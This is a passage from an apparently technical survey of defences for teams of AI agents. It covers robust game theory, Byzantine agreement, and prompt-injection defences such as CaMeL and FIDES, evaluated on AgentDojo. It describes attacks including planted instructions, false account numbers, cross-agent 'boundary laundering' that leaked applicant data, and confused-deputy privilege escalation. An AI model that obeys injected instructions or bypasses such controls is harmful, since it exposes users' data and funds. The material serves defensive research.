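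In the solution that Li and colleagues call an *ex interim* robust Markov perfect Bayesian equilibrium, each honest agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule and acts optimally given that belief, while the attacker responds in the most harmful way. Li and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists if there are finitely many agents, states, observations and actions, policies are stationary (do not change over time), and the set of types is compact, as any finite set is. The equilibrium may require random choices.

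If every type has a prior probability above zero, the *ex interim* policy does at least as well as the *ex ante* policy against the worst attacker as time goes to infinity, because the agents' beliefs converge to the true types.

This result does not guarantee protection, because an attack can do its damage long before the beliefs converge. Convergence also requires the types to behave differently. If a compromised agent imitates an honest one perfectly, each observation is equally likely from either, and Bayes' rule leaves the belief unchanged. The attacker does no harm while it imitates an honest agent, but it can wait to attack until the harm would be greatest. The model also allows only one attacker per episode, who cannot switch to a different agent partway through.

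The trained system differs from the equilibrium in the theorem. Computing an exact belief requires knowing the other agents' policies, which an agent does not know after deployment, so Li and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the belief. They prove that their training method converges under certain conditions, but acknowledge that a global guarantee from finite data, without restrictive assumptions, remains an open problem.

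Li and colleagues tested the method on a small matrix game, a foraging task and a StarCraft battle in which four soldiers face three. After training each team, they fixed its policy and trained a new attacker against each member in turn. The team's rewards came close to the highest achievable under attack and matched those of an ideal team that knew the true types. The result is more convincing because the attacks were adaptive, but each attacker controlled only one agent, as the model assumes. They also averaged the rewards over a wider range of disturbances, adding random actions, noisy observations and attackers trained against other methods. On that average, the method beat the alternatives by about 6% in each of the first two tasks and 25% in StarCraft.

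### Trust, act alone or probe

A small example shows how the choice of objective changes the defence. An agent can trust a partner, which yields 10 if the partner is honest and 0 if it is compromised, or act alone, which yields 6. The agent can also give up 1 for a probe that reveals the partner's type, then trust an honest partner or act alone if the partner is compromised.

If the chance of compromise is 0.3, the expected values are:

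- trust: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7
- act alone: 6
- probe: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 − 1 = 7.8.

A Bayesian agent therefore probes, but a max-min agent acts alone, because acting alone yields 6 whatever the partner's type, while probing could yield only 5.

The original answer is optimal against the attacker in the model, who is assumed to be unable to pass the probe. If a compromised partner always passes, the agent loses 1 by probing and then trusts everyone. Probing is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6, and trusting without a probe becomes the best choice at 7. If a compromised partner passes with probability r, probing is worth 7.8 − 1.8r, which exceeds 7 only when r is below 4/9.

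The agent's best choice also depends on q, the probability that its partner is compromised. With a reliable probe, the agent should trust the partner if q is below 1/6, probe if q is between 1/6 and 3/4, and act alone if q is above 3/4. A designer may not know q, and attackers can change it. If a team always trusts partners from a particular supplier because they have rarely caused trouble, that supplier becomes a better target.

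Aggarwal and How (2026), in *Beyond Bayesian Nash*, study this weakness in a game of capture the flag. The searching team believes the flag is on the right with probability 60% and on the left with probability 40%, but the defending team knows where it is. A search plan that is optimal for that belief can do badly if the defenders influence where the flag goes. The hidden type here is the flag's location rather than a teammate's loyalty, but the difficulty with the prior is the same.

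One alternative is to minimise regret, the difference between what the team gets and the most it could have got if it had known the type. In the partner example, the most it could have got is 10 with an honest partner and 6 with a compromised one.

| Choice | Honest partner | Compromised partner | Expected value at q = 0.3 | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 10 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
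| Act alone | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Reliable probe | 9 | 5 | 7.8 | 5 | 1 |
| Probe that the attacker can pass | 9 | −1 | 6 | −1 | 7 |

Minimising the largest regret requires no prior estimate of q, but the resulting choice still depends on whether the attacker can pass the probe. If the probe is reliable, the rule leads the agent to use it. If the attacker can pass the probe and the agent has to settle on a single option, the rule leads it to act alone, whereas the Bayesian agent with q = 0.3 would trust the partner.

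Aggarwal and How propose a compromise between using the whole prior and ignoring it. Types that were rare under the prior stay rare, while the opponent may redistribute probability freely among the common ones. The team then minimises its largest regret over the common types. In their simulated games, this gave substantially better worst-case results than the Bayesian solution. The method depends on which types the designer classes as rare. If the agent in the example treated a compromised partner as too rare to consider, its largest regret from trusting would be zero, and it would always trust.

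### Certificates for messages

Some defences don't require estimating which agents are compromised, only a limit on how many false messages an agent receives. In *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (2022), Sun, Zheng and colleagues derive one for teams whose members communicate. They assume that an attacker can change messages in any way but controls fewer than half of those an agent receives.

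In the defence called the Ablated Message Ensemble, each agent learns during training to act on its own observations and a small random sample of the messages it receives. After deployment, the agent works out which action it would choose for every possible sample of that size. It then takes the most common action or, if actions are numbers such as speeds, the median.

Suppose an agent receives nine messages and samples them in pairs. There are 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 possible pairs. If two messages are false, 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs contain only true messages, and the other 15 contain at least one false message. If three are false, the number of pairs with only true messages falls to 6 × 5 / 2 = 15, and the other 21 contain at least one false message.

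For numerical actions, the guarantee requires more than half the samples to be clean. With two false messages, 21 of the 36 pairs are clean. Even if all 15 contaminated pairs give an extremely high speed, the median stays within the range of speeds from the clean pairs. With three false messages, the contaminated pairs outnumber the clean ones and may move the median outside that range.

When actions are chosen from a list, having mostly clean pairs is not enough, because the clean pairs may disagree. If their 21 votes split evenly among three actions, 15 contaminated pairs voting together would win. Sun and colleagues therefore require the winning action to receive more votes than there are contaminated pairs. With two false messages, it needs at least 16 votes, so at least one clean pair must have voted for it. The agent can check this at every step by counting votes, but it has to assume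 an upper limit on the number of false messages.

Smaller samples tolerate more false messages:

| False messages out of nine | Clean single messages (of 9) | Clean pairs (of 36) | Clean triples (of 84) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 28 | 56 |
| 2 | 7 | 21 | 35 |
| 3 | 6 | 15 | 20 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

For numerical actions, the guarantee covers up to four false messages if the agent considers messages one at a time, two if it considers them in pairs, and one if it considers them in threes. But an agent that acts on one message at a time cannot combine information from several teammates. Sun and colleagues found that larger samples improved results when there was no attack but weakened protection against attacks.

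For listed actions, the guarantee ensures that the agent takes an action it might have taken after reading some sample of honest messages. The agent's total reward is then no lower than the worst it could have earned by acting on random honest samples. The agent can still make poor decisions if some honest samples lead to them.

For numerical actions, the chosen value only has to lie between values that clean samples suggest. In an example from Sun and colleagues, honest messages suggest that a car drive at 40 or 50 miles per hour, so 45 should also be safe. For steering, however, the permitted range can include unsafe values. If some honest messages lead a car to swerve left around an obstacle and others lead it to swerve right, a false message could make it drive straight into the obstacle while staying within the range.

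The method also relies on honest messages that overlap in content. If only one robot can see a spill, most of the samples leave out its warning, and the vote may go against it.

Sun and colleagues tested the defence on a food-gathering game and a simulated inventory problem, against attackers trained to minimise one victim's reward. With one or two false messages, the defended victim did about as well as without an attack, as expected from the theory. Undefended agents sometimes did worse than an agent that ignored all messages. With three false messages, the defence still beat the alternatives. This is useful evidence about the attackers tested, but it does not guarantee the same result against a stronger attacker.

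*Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies a different kind of certificate to language-model agents that receive numerical reports from their neighbours. The defence adds random noise to the reports many times and uses the decision that comes up most often. If that decision has probability at least p_A and every other at most p_B, the certificate covers changes up to a radius of

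r = (σ/2) × [Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B)],

where σ is the size of the noise and Ψ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With noise of one metre, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is about 1.28 metres. This suits an attacker who can shift a reported position slightly. Sun and colleagues' method covers an attacker who can replace a message entirely, but only if enough other messages are honest.

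Probabilistic certificates also weaken when a system makes many decisions in a row. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) considers conversations with a single language model. If each turn has a certified chance p of being safe, multiplying these chances gives pᵏ for k turns, which shrinks quickly for the same reason that repeated attempts favour an attacker. The paper therefore develops tighter bounds. When the agent considers every sample, Sun and colleagues' guarantee is certain at each step where its conditions hold, so it does not shrink in this way. If there are too many samples to consider and the agent uses a random selection, the guarantee becomes probabilistic.

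A defence's effectiveness also depends on where the false information enters. *MIRROR* (2026) protects messages between language-model agents by sending copies over several routes and accepting the version that enough copies agree on. It gives no protection if the sender is compromised, because all the copies are then false. Sun and colleagues compare messages from different senders, so a compromised sender contributes only one false message. Neither method helps when a compromised agent causes harm through its own actions, the threat that both Li and colleagues and Sun and Wang study.

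### When no policy is best

Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, give each agent an adversary that knows the true state and can show the agent a different one from a permitted set. They prove that the solution designers usually look for, a policy that is best in every state, may not exist under the worst attack.

When an attacker can alter what a robot senses, there may be no policy that is best in every situation. Suppose either the left or the right aisle is open, and the robot earns 1 for choosing the open one and 0 otherwise. The attacker can make either situation look like the other. Let x be the probability that the robot goes left when its sensors show the left aisle open, and y the probability that it goes left when they show the right aisle open. Under the worst attack, its expected reward is min(x, y)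 if the left aisle is really open and 1 − max(x, y) if the right one is. Always going left earns 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, and always going right does the reverse, but no policy earns 1 in both.

Han and colleagues also show that a robust version of Nash equilibrium may not exist. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its policy alone. The robust version requires this to hold in every state at once, despite the attacker's interference. But policies that are stable in one state may conflict with those needed in another, and the agents cannot tell which state they are in. Li and colleagues' existence theorem does not contradict this, because their attacker replaces actions and does not alter observations.

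Han and colleagues suggest a less demanding goal. The designer weights each starting state by its probability and maximises the average reward under the worst attack. They prove that a policy achieving this maximum exists whenever the numbers of states and actions are finite. In the aisle example, if the left aisle is open 80% of the time, the robot should always go left, which gives an average reward of 0.8. It gets no reward in the other 20% of cases, so a company that cannot accept failure there needs a sensor the attacker cannot reach. The solution again depends on prior probabilities, this time about the environment.

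In tests, teams trained for this goal did better than teams trained by three standard methods. In a navigation task, for instance, their average score under attack was −401, against −516 for the best alternative. However, the attackers came from the new method's own training. The test shows that the team had learned to resist those attackers, but training a new attacker against the finished team would have been a stricter check.

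### What a team can learn from past attacks

Sun and Wang prove that a designer can't always learn an attacker's options from experience alone. Their learner observes the team's planned actions, the rewards and the resulting states, but not what the compromised agents actually did.

Suppose a planner can choose method A or method B, and each has always had a payoff of 1. A compromised agent could reduce the payoff of one method to 0 but cannot affect the other. The agent has behaved honestly so far, so the records are the same whichever method is vulnerable. Any rule the planner uses will therefore choose the vulnerable method at least half the time in at least one of the two cases.

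Sun and Wang measure this with two kinds of regret over K episodes. Return regret compares the reward the team actually received with the best worst-case reward that any policy can secure. Security regret compares that same best worst-case reward with the worst case of the policies the team used. They are linked by an exact equation:

security regret = return regret + D_K,

where D_K is the total extra harm that the attacker could have done but did not. In the example, return regret is zero, yet security regret in one of the worlds is at least K/2. The team cannot observe D_K, so a good record does not show that its policies are secure.

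The result doesn't rule out learning. If the attacker always does the most damage it can, D_K is zero and experience becomes informative. For that case, Sun and Wang give a learning method whose security regret grows no faster than H²S√(AK), up to logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states and A the number of joint actions. The average regret per episode therefore shrinks as K grows. But an attacker who is saving a damaging move for later has a strong incentive not to provide such data. A designer can avoid the problem by finding out directly what a compromised agent could do, for instance by inspecting its permissions.

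### Computation and trained networks

Even when a solution exists, finding it may take too long. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the size of the team. Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, joint actions. Sun and Wang's method also assumes a procedure that can approximately solve a difficult planning problem in each episode, but they do not show that a fast one exists.

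Computing an equilibrium can be hard even for a small team. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) proves that computing an approximate Nash equilibrium is CLS-complete for two teammates against one adversary, which places it among the hardest problems in a class for which nobody knows a generally fast method. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) gives related hardness results for games between two teams that each have a fixed number of players. Teammates who cannot share everything they see resemble a single player who forgets things, and finding even an approximately optimal strategy for such a player is NP-hard. These results concern the hardest games of each kind, so a particular team's problem may still be manageable.

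Computing costs affect attackers too. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point to Halpern and Pass's computational Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by switching to another algorithm once the cost of running it is included. A defence could then be adequate because defeating it would cost the attacker more than they would gain. The designer would need to know the attacker's computing costs, which can fall quickly.

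In practice, researchers usually train neural networks to approximate the solution, and a theorem about the exact solution does not automatically apply to the network. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 82,000 experiments on simulated robots, traffic signals and power grids. Some of the researchers also worked on the Bayesian defence. In 9 of 18 tasks, training settings such as learning rates influenced the results more than the choice of algorithm did. A designer may therefore gain more from adjusting the settings than from switching to a theoretically better algorithm.

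In the same experiments, robustness to one kind of disturbance often did not carry over to another. Policies that coped with disturbed actions could fail when observations were disturbed. The robustness of the earlier Bayesian defence did carry over in its tests, and its designers argued that false observations do harm only by changing an agent's actions. They were right about how the harm occurs, but false observations can change the actions of honest agents that the model treats as reliable. The larger study is better evidence about trained teams in general, but it mostly covers standard algorithms and does not refute the result for the Bayesian defence.

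### Security games at Los Angeles airport

Game theory has guided real security decisions for years, though for human patrols rather than teams of AI agents. In a Stackelberg security game, the defender has too few patrols to guard every target, so it commits to a probability of guarding each one. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) describes the usual solution, in which the attacker observes these probabilities before choosing a target.

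Suppose an airport has one patrol and two terminals, and an attacker wants to cause the greatest loss. An attack on an unguarded terminal causes a loss of 8 at the first and 4 at the second, and an attack on a guarded terminal causes none. If the patrol always guards the first terminal, the attacker chooses the second and causes a loss of 4. If the patrol guards the first with probability x and the second otherwise, the expected losses from attacking the first and second are 8(1 − x) and 4x. These are equal at x = 2/3, where an attack on either terminal causes an expected loss of about 2.7.

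Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a system based on this idea, in 2007. According to *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016), it randomised the checkpoints on roads into the airport and the routes of dog patrols inside the terminals. The US Federal Air Marshal Service and the Coast Guard later adopted related systems. *AI for Social Impact* (2020), an account from the research programme that developed ARMOR, says that airport safety experts helped estimate the loss from an attack on each target and that the airport supplied detailed passenger data. The model's payoffs were therefore estimates for that airport.

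ARMOR's effect on the airport's safety is harder to measure, because attacks were too rare to compare before and after. The police kept using the system for ten years, which shows that they found it practical. They also recorded a significant increase in seizures of guns and drugs, but that number depends partly on how much contraband passes through, and the game was not designed to prevent smuggling. The researchers later ran a much larger field evaluation of a related system on the Los Angeles Metro, where fare evasion is common enough to study directly.

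The model also makes strong assumptions about the attacker. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025) notes that classical versions require known payoffs, full rationality and complete knowledge of the game. Some departures from these assumptions are harmless in the airport example, where an attacker who chooses the wrong terminal does no more damage because the expected loss is the same at both.

A leaked schedule is more serious than leaked probabilities. An attacker who knows the probabilities but not today's patrol can cause an expected loss of about 2.7. An attacker who learns each day's patrol in advance always attacks the unguarded terminal, which raises the expected loss to (2/3) × 4 + (1/3) × 8, or about 5.3. This is worse than the loss of 4 from always guarding the first terminal.

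## Defences derived from system design

Equilibrium-based defences depend on estimates of what an attacker wants and can do. A designer can also build a team of agents so that certain failures cannot happen, whatever its models output. Two methods for this come from older computer science. Byzantine agreement lets a group reach a common decision even if some members send false messages, and information-flow rules stop untrusted data from triggering sensitive actions.

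### Agreement among members who may lie

Pease, Shostak and Lamport posed the agreement problem in 1980. One member of a group sends an order to the others, who then compare what they received. Faulty members can do anything, including telling different members different things. A solution has to meet two conditions:

- All honest members settle on the same order.
- If the sender is honest, they settle on the order it sent.

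If messages carry no signatures, a group with f faulty members can guarantee both conditions only if it has at least 3f + 1 members, so a group of three cannot tolerate one faulty member. Suppose a planner tells a payer to buy, but a web reader reports that the planner told it to wait. Either the web reader is lying about an honest planner, or the planner sent two different orders. The payer cannot tell which, so it has to buy in both cases, because buying is correct if the planner is honest. By the same reasoning, an honest web reader told to wait has to wait. A faulty planner can therefore make the two honest agents disagree.

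Adding a fourth member solves the problem. Each of the three recipients now has three reports of the order, one direct and two relayed, and follows the majority. If the sender is honest, at most one report is false, so the majority is correct. If the sender is faulty, all three recipients are honest, so they see the same three reports and make the same decision.

Signatures relax the bound because they would let the payer prove that the planner had sent conflicting orders. A trusted manager also relaxes it. The group of five that Wang and colleagues describe can tolerate two compromised agents because a manager collects one answer from each agent and counts the answers.

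Agents can agree on a false answer. If every honest agent reads the same forged web page, they can all agree on the wrong bank account without violating either condition. The protocol also needs several agents that do the same job. The purchasing team has only one agent in each role, so it would have to add copies to use one.

### Seven copies of one model

With seven agents, the bound allows two faulty members. Suppose an attacker compromises each agent with probability 5%, independently of the others. The chance that three or more fail is

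Σ (k = 3 to 7) C(7, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95⁷⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.4%,

where C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents from seven. The group is about 13 times less likely to fail than a single agent.

Suppose the seven agents are copies of one language model and read the same page. If 5% of pages contain text that fools every copy, the group fails 5% of the time, as often as a single agent would. Going from seven agents to ten, which tolerate three failures, lowers the failure rate to about 0.1% if the agents fail independently, but the rate for the copies stays at 5%.

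Even a little correlation between agents' failures matters. If a shared cause compromises all seven agents 1% of the time, and independent causes account for the rest of each agent's 5%, the group fails about 1.2% of the time, mostly because of the shared cause. A designer can reduce this risk by using different models, separate sources of information and separate administrators, but has to measure how often the agents fail together. Different brand names alone are weak evidence of independence, since two models may have been trained on much of the same text.

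### Language models as voters

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested whether language-model agents could reach agreement by conversation. In groups of 4, 8 or 16, each agent started with a number between 0 and 50, and no agent gained from the group choosing any particular number. The agents exchanged proposals and reasons for up to 50 rounds, and a group succeeded if all its honest agents settled on the same number and one of them had started with it.

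Berdoz and colleagues tested whether groups of AI agents could agree on a number. Without any attacker, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded, with the larger of two models reaching 67.4% and the smaller 15.8%. Merely telling the larger model that malicious agents might be present lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. When the researchers added attackers, groups mostly ran out of time rather than agreeing on an invalid number.

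The attackers were weaker than classical theory allows, because they had to send everyone the same message. The experiment also covered only one attack strategy and two fairly small models from one family, so stronger models may do better. But without an attacker, a few lines of ordinary code could solve the game in one round by making every agent adopt the lowest proposal. Designers have good reason to run the protocol in software and use the models only to generate proposals.

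Other researchers have adapted the protocols to use the models' judgement. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) gives more weight to answers from confident agents and reports strong results with 85.7% of agents (six out of seven) faulty. This result is experimental, not a guarantee, so it does not contradict the classical bound. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) argues that the method assumes faulty agents report their confidence honestly. In its own method, each recipient judges the answers it receives, so a sender cannot gain influence just by claiming to be certain, though it could still write a convincing wrong answer.

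In some protocols, agents vote on one proposal at a time, each made by a leader. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) points out that a majority may then accept a poor answer when better ones were available, and that several faulty leaders in a row cause long delays. It proposes a method without leaders. The classical consensus conditions do not address the problem of poor answers, because they require agents to agree on an answer without requiring that it be good.

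### Least privilege and labels

While agreement protocols limit how far compromised agents can sway a group, information-flow rules limit what malicious data can make an agent do. These rules start from the principle of least privilege, which gives each component only the access it needs for its job. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* notes that agents typically have access to all their tools, even those the current task doesn't require. The right permissions also change from task to task, and the user setting the task may not know how to specify them.

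Labels allow finer control. Software attaches a label to each piece of data, recording where it came from and who may read it. Anything computed from several pieces inherits the restrictions of all of them. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which a summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Cara may read the first document and Bob, Cara and Dan may read the second, only Bob and Cara may read the summary.

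Any part of a language model's input might influence any part of its output, so the cautious rule is to apply all of the input's restrictions to the output. Under this rule, an agent that reads one untrusted web page could no longer take sensitive actions for the rest of the task.

Simon Willison, a software developer, proposed a defence against prompt injection in 2023. One model plans and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. The planner can pass on the second model's answer by referring to it by name, without seeing what it contains.

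### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, a defence that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), combines Willison's separation with labels. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its steps:

1. The planning model receives the user's request, which CaMeL trusts, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
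3. The interpreter stores each tool's result in a variable that the planning model does not see.
4. If the program needs a fact from untrusted text, such as a price, it asks the quarantined model to extract it in a fixed format.
5. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and permitted readers, and passes the labels on to anything computed from it.
6. Before each tool call, a security policy inspects the arguments and their labels and either allows or refuses the call.

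Steps 1 to 4 are meant to provide control-flow integrity, which means that untrusted data can influence which of the program's existing branches runs but cannot add a new action. If the program contains no action that sends an email, an instruction on a web page cannot add one. The last two steps address planned actions that use false or confidential data.

The design makes this property plausible, but Debenedetti and colleagues did not prove that the whole system has it, and they called formalisation a crucial direction for further work. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found gaps in the tracking. The interpreter can miss information that a program reveals by skipping a step, and the software that restarts a failed program can leak a little information at each attempt. These gaps mainly affect the protection of secrets, but they show that a system based on a sound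 idea can still have flaws in its implementation.

### What CaMeL costs on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024. Two of its creators later worked on CaMeL. AgentDojo contains 97 harmless tasks in four simulated settings: 40 in an office workspace, 21 in the messaging service Slack, 20 in travel booking and 16 in banking. To test security, it plants an attacker's instructions in data that the agent's tools return. Pairing every task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 949 cases in a recent version. Programs check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker achieved their goal.

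CaMeL stopped nearly all of these attacks in its designers' evaluation. Garby and colleagues report that two succeeded. In one, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's text matching counted the quotation as a successful attack. In the other, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a document said, and the attacker had changed the document. CaMeL's designers consider that case outside their threat model.

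Three later groups ran CaMeL themselves. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, ran it in all four settings. Nikolaou and colleagues also ran it in all four, but without attacks. Garby and colleagues ran it on the banking tasks three times with each of two models.

| Test of CaMeL with policies on | Successful attacks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, all settings | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 |
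| Garby and colleagues, banking | None in completed runs | 18 of 48 with each model |
| Nikolaou and colleagues, all settings | Not tested | 49 of 97 |

Switching on CaMeL's policies roughly halved the number of completed tasks in the banking tests. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of other systems, but the later tests do not support this when the policies are on. The results of these tests depend on the planning model, the policies and the adapters that connect CaMeL to the benchmark. Some tasks failed for reasons unrelated to the policies. In Nikolaou and colleagues' test, 22 of the 97 plans ran but did not do what the user wanted, and a stronger planning model would probably have avoided some of these failures.

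The zeros in the table also need interpretation, because only 47 of the 144 banking cases test the labels and policies. In the other 97, according to Garby and colleagues, the attack needs an action that a plan for the user's task would never contain, so planning before reading is generally enough to stop it. Even with a perfect score on the 47 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the defence's success rate runs from 92.4% to 100%.

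### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, uses similar parts but plans one step at a time. After each tool call, the planning model receives the trusted results and only the names of the variables that hold untrusted ones, then chooses its next action. A policy can require that the decision to act came from trusted information and that everyone who will receive a message is allowed to read its contents.

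This lets FIDES handle some tasks whose steps depend on what it reads. Suppose a user asks the agent to schedule a meeting if an email requests one. The quarantined model can reduce the email to a yes or no, and a policy may let the planner see that answer. The attacker can still make the answer wrong, but can influence the planner through only one bit. Such limits weaken with repetition, since 20 yes-or-no answers can convey any one of more than a million messages.

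With policies on, FIDES stopped every AgentDojo attack that Costa and colleagues judged to be real. AgentDojo counted three attacks as successful, which they attributed to its scoring or to actions that the policies allowed. The policies again greatly reduced the number of tasks completed. With GPT-4o, averaged equally across the four settings, an ordinary agent completed 84% of harmless tasks without policies and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with them. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent grew to 16 percentage points.

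Costa and colleagues prove that their labelled planning loop can enforce explicit secrecy, meaning that no secret value flows directly into something an outsider can see. An outsider may still learn something about a secret from which actions the agent takes. The researchers considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive because it would forbid almost any public action after the agent had read a secret. Their proof also treats the language model as deterministic, so that the same input always produces the same output.

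Planning after each step takes more computing. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The two versions completed similar numbers of tasks, but the CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens (units of text) as an undefended agent, and the FIDES version used 29.6 times as many.

### The purchasing team under these rules

A company could apply the same rules to its purchasing team. The planner writes a program that collects offers, compares prices and pays the winner. Everything the web reader extracts from suppliers' pages carries the label "untrusted". One of Nikolaou and colleagues' policies covers payments:

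AG( send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted) ).

AG means "at every point in every possible run", and "tainted" means that a value may derive from untrusted data. The formula means that the team may never send money if the recipient or the amount came from an untrusted source. If a fraudster puts a false account number on a page, the number keeps its "tainted" label up to the payment step, where the software refuses the payment.

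If applied strictly, this policy would also block every legitimate purchase whose price came from a supplier's page. The company could relax it by still requiring the account to come from the approved list but accepting untrusted prices below a fixed limit.

| Attempted deception | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| False account number on a page | Blocked | The account is not from the approved list |
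| Hidden instruction to email bank statements | No effect | The program has no such step |
| Price above the limit | Blocked | The policy checks the amount |
| False claim by an approved supplier about quality or delivery | May succeed | The program uses such claims to choose an offer |
| Forged invoice that staff told the team to pay as written | Depends on the policy | A rule that admits genuine invoices on trust also admits forged ones |

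The supplier's false claim about delivery succeeds without breaking a rule. It influences which branch of the program runs, and the payment is for an acceptable amount and goes to an approved account. The company needs reviews, samples or a delivery record to detect the lie, and an independent check, such as a matching purchase order, to detect the forged invoice.

### When one agent instructs another

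A team of agents can be unsafe even if each agent runs CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), co-written by one of CaMeL's designers, describes a system of three such agents. One retrieved job applicants' details from a database, another coordinated the work and a third sent messages. An instruction planted in the database did not alter the first two agents' plans, but the coordinator copied a summary of the data into its request to the third agent. The third agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from a trusted user, and the agent sent the applicants' details to an outsider.

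Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that any hierarchy of two or more such agents can fail this way on some request if the agents are flexible enough to pass results to one another and one of their tools returns untrusted data. The purchasing team would have the same weakness if its planner copied the text of an offer into its instruction to the payer.

The solution gives each request two parts, an instruction and a set of sealed variables. The interpreter ensures that the instruction does not depend on any tool's output. It also keeps the labels on the variables as they pass between agents. For example, the planner could tell the payer to pay the supplier in variable 1 the amount in variable 2, and the payer's planning model would never see the supplier's text.

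To test this, they divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the two-part requests. The small difference between the last two understates the weakness, because the attacks came from a benchmark for single agents and did not target the boundaries between agents. One model, GPT-5.5, resisted all 949 attacks even without CaMeL, which suggests the attacks were too weak to test it well.

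The new protocol lowers task success only slightly more than CaMeL alone does. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and two-part requests lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the corresponding drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points. No security policies were active in these tests, so the figures don't account for legitimate actions that policies would have blocked.

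Agents can also misuse one another's permissions. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji and Wu, 2026) studies attacks in which an agent without a permission persuades another to act for it, a version of the confused deputy problem. The paper's defence tracks information across the whole system and checks each tool call against central rules. An agent that makes payments, for example, would have to consider whose request it was carrying out as well as whether it was allowed to pay.

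### Different owners and free text

CaMeL and FIDES both assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy and that the attacker controls only some of the data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) states this threat model explicitly. It excludes a compromised planner. Policies that depend only on labels could still stop such a planner from paying an unapproved account, but only if the planner cannot alter the labels or the policies. *Bounded Agents* tests for this kind of protection by inserting the attacker's tool calls directly, so the result does not depend on whether the model was fooled.

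The assumptions are harder to satisfy when agents have different principals. A supplier's agent might label its offer "trusted", but the purchasing company cannot inspect the software that attached the label. The company can treat everything from outside as untrusted, which preserves its own guarantee but limits what it can do with the offer. Or it can accept the supplier's labels, which makes the guarantee depend on the supplier. Even two honest companies may disagree about which data to trust, because a supplier has more reason than its customer to trust the supplier's price list.

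Peters-Gill and colleagues' proof covers teams of agents arranged as a tree, with one user at the top and instructions flowing downwards. Agents that talk as equals may have no common user whose request defines what is allowed. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave teams of equals, and teams that communicate through shared memory, to future work.

A purchasing planner that negotiates in free text has to read the supplier's arguments, so it is no longer separate from untrusted data. The company can restrict the exchange to fields such as price, quantity and delivery date, which protects the planner but prevents it from discussing anything the form does not cover. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) offers a partial alternative, in which an agent that has read untrusted text may still use tools, but only those that its labels permit. A negotiating agent could then look up a product's specifications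 but not approve a payment.

### Proofs about actions

Designers can use formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification, on agents that read open-ended text, because the rules constrain actions and need not interpret the text. For example, a rule that money may go only to approved accounts applies in the same way whatever text an agent reads, even if the designers cannot read the language. This is the reply to a common objection that formal verification cannot scale to open-ended language because nobody can list every misleading sentence or define "a persuasive lie" precisely enough for a proof.

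Nikolaou and colleagues' system translates an agent's plan into a finite set of states, then uses a model checker to examine every possible path through them before the agent acts. This also allows rules about order, such as requiring approval before a payment. They found that 22 of 28 CaMeL policies could be checked fully in advance. Most of the other six depended on facts known only later, such as who can read a file when the agent shares it. Because the checker assumes a loop might run any number of times, it can reject some safe plans.

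Garby and colleagues went further and proved a guarantee for every program in a small language they designed, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running. A proof-checking program verified the theorem, which treats the model's answers as random draws and assumes nothing about what they mean. In banking tests with three models, an agent built on this language resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks and completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on.

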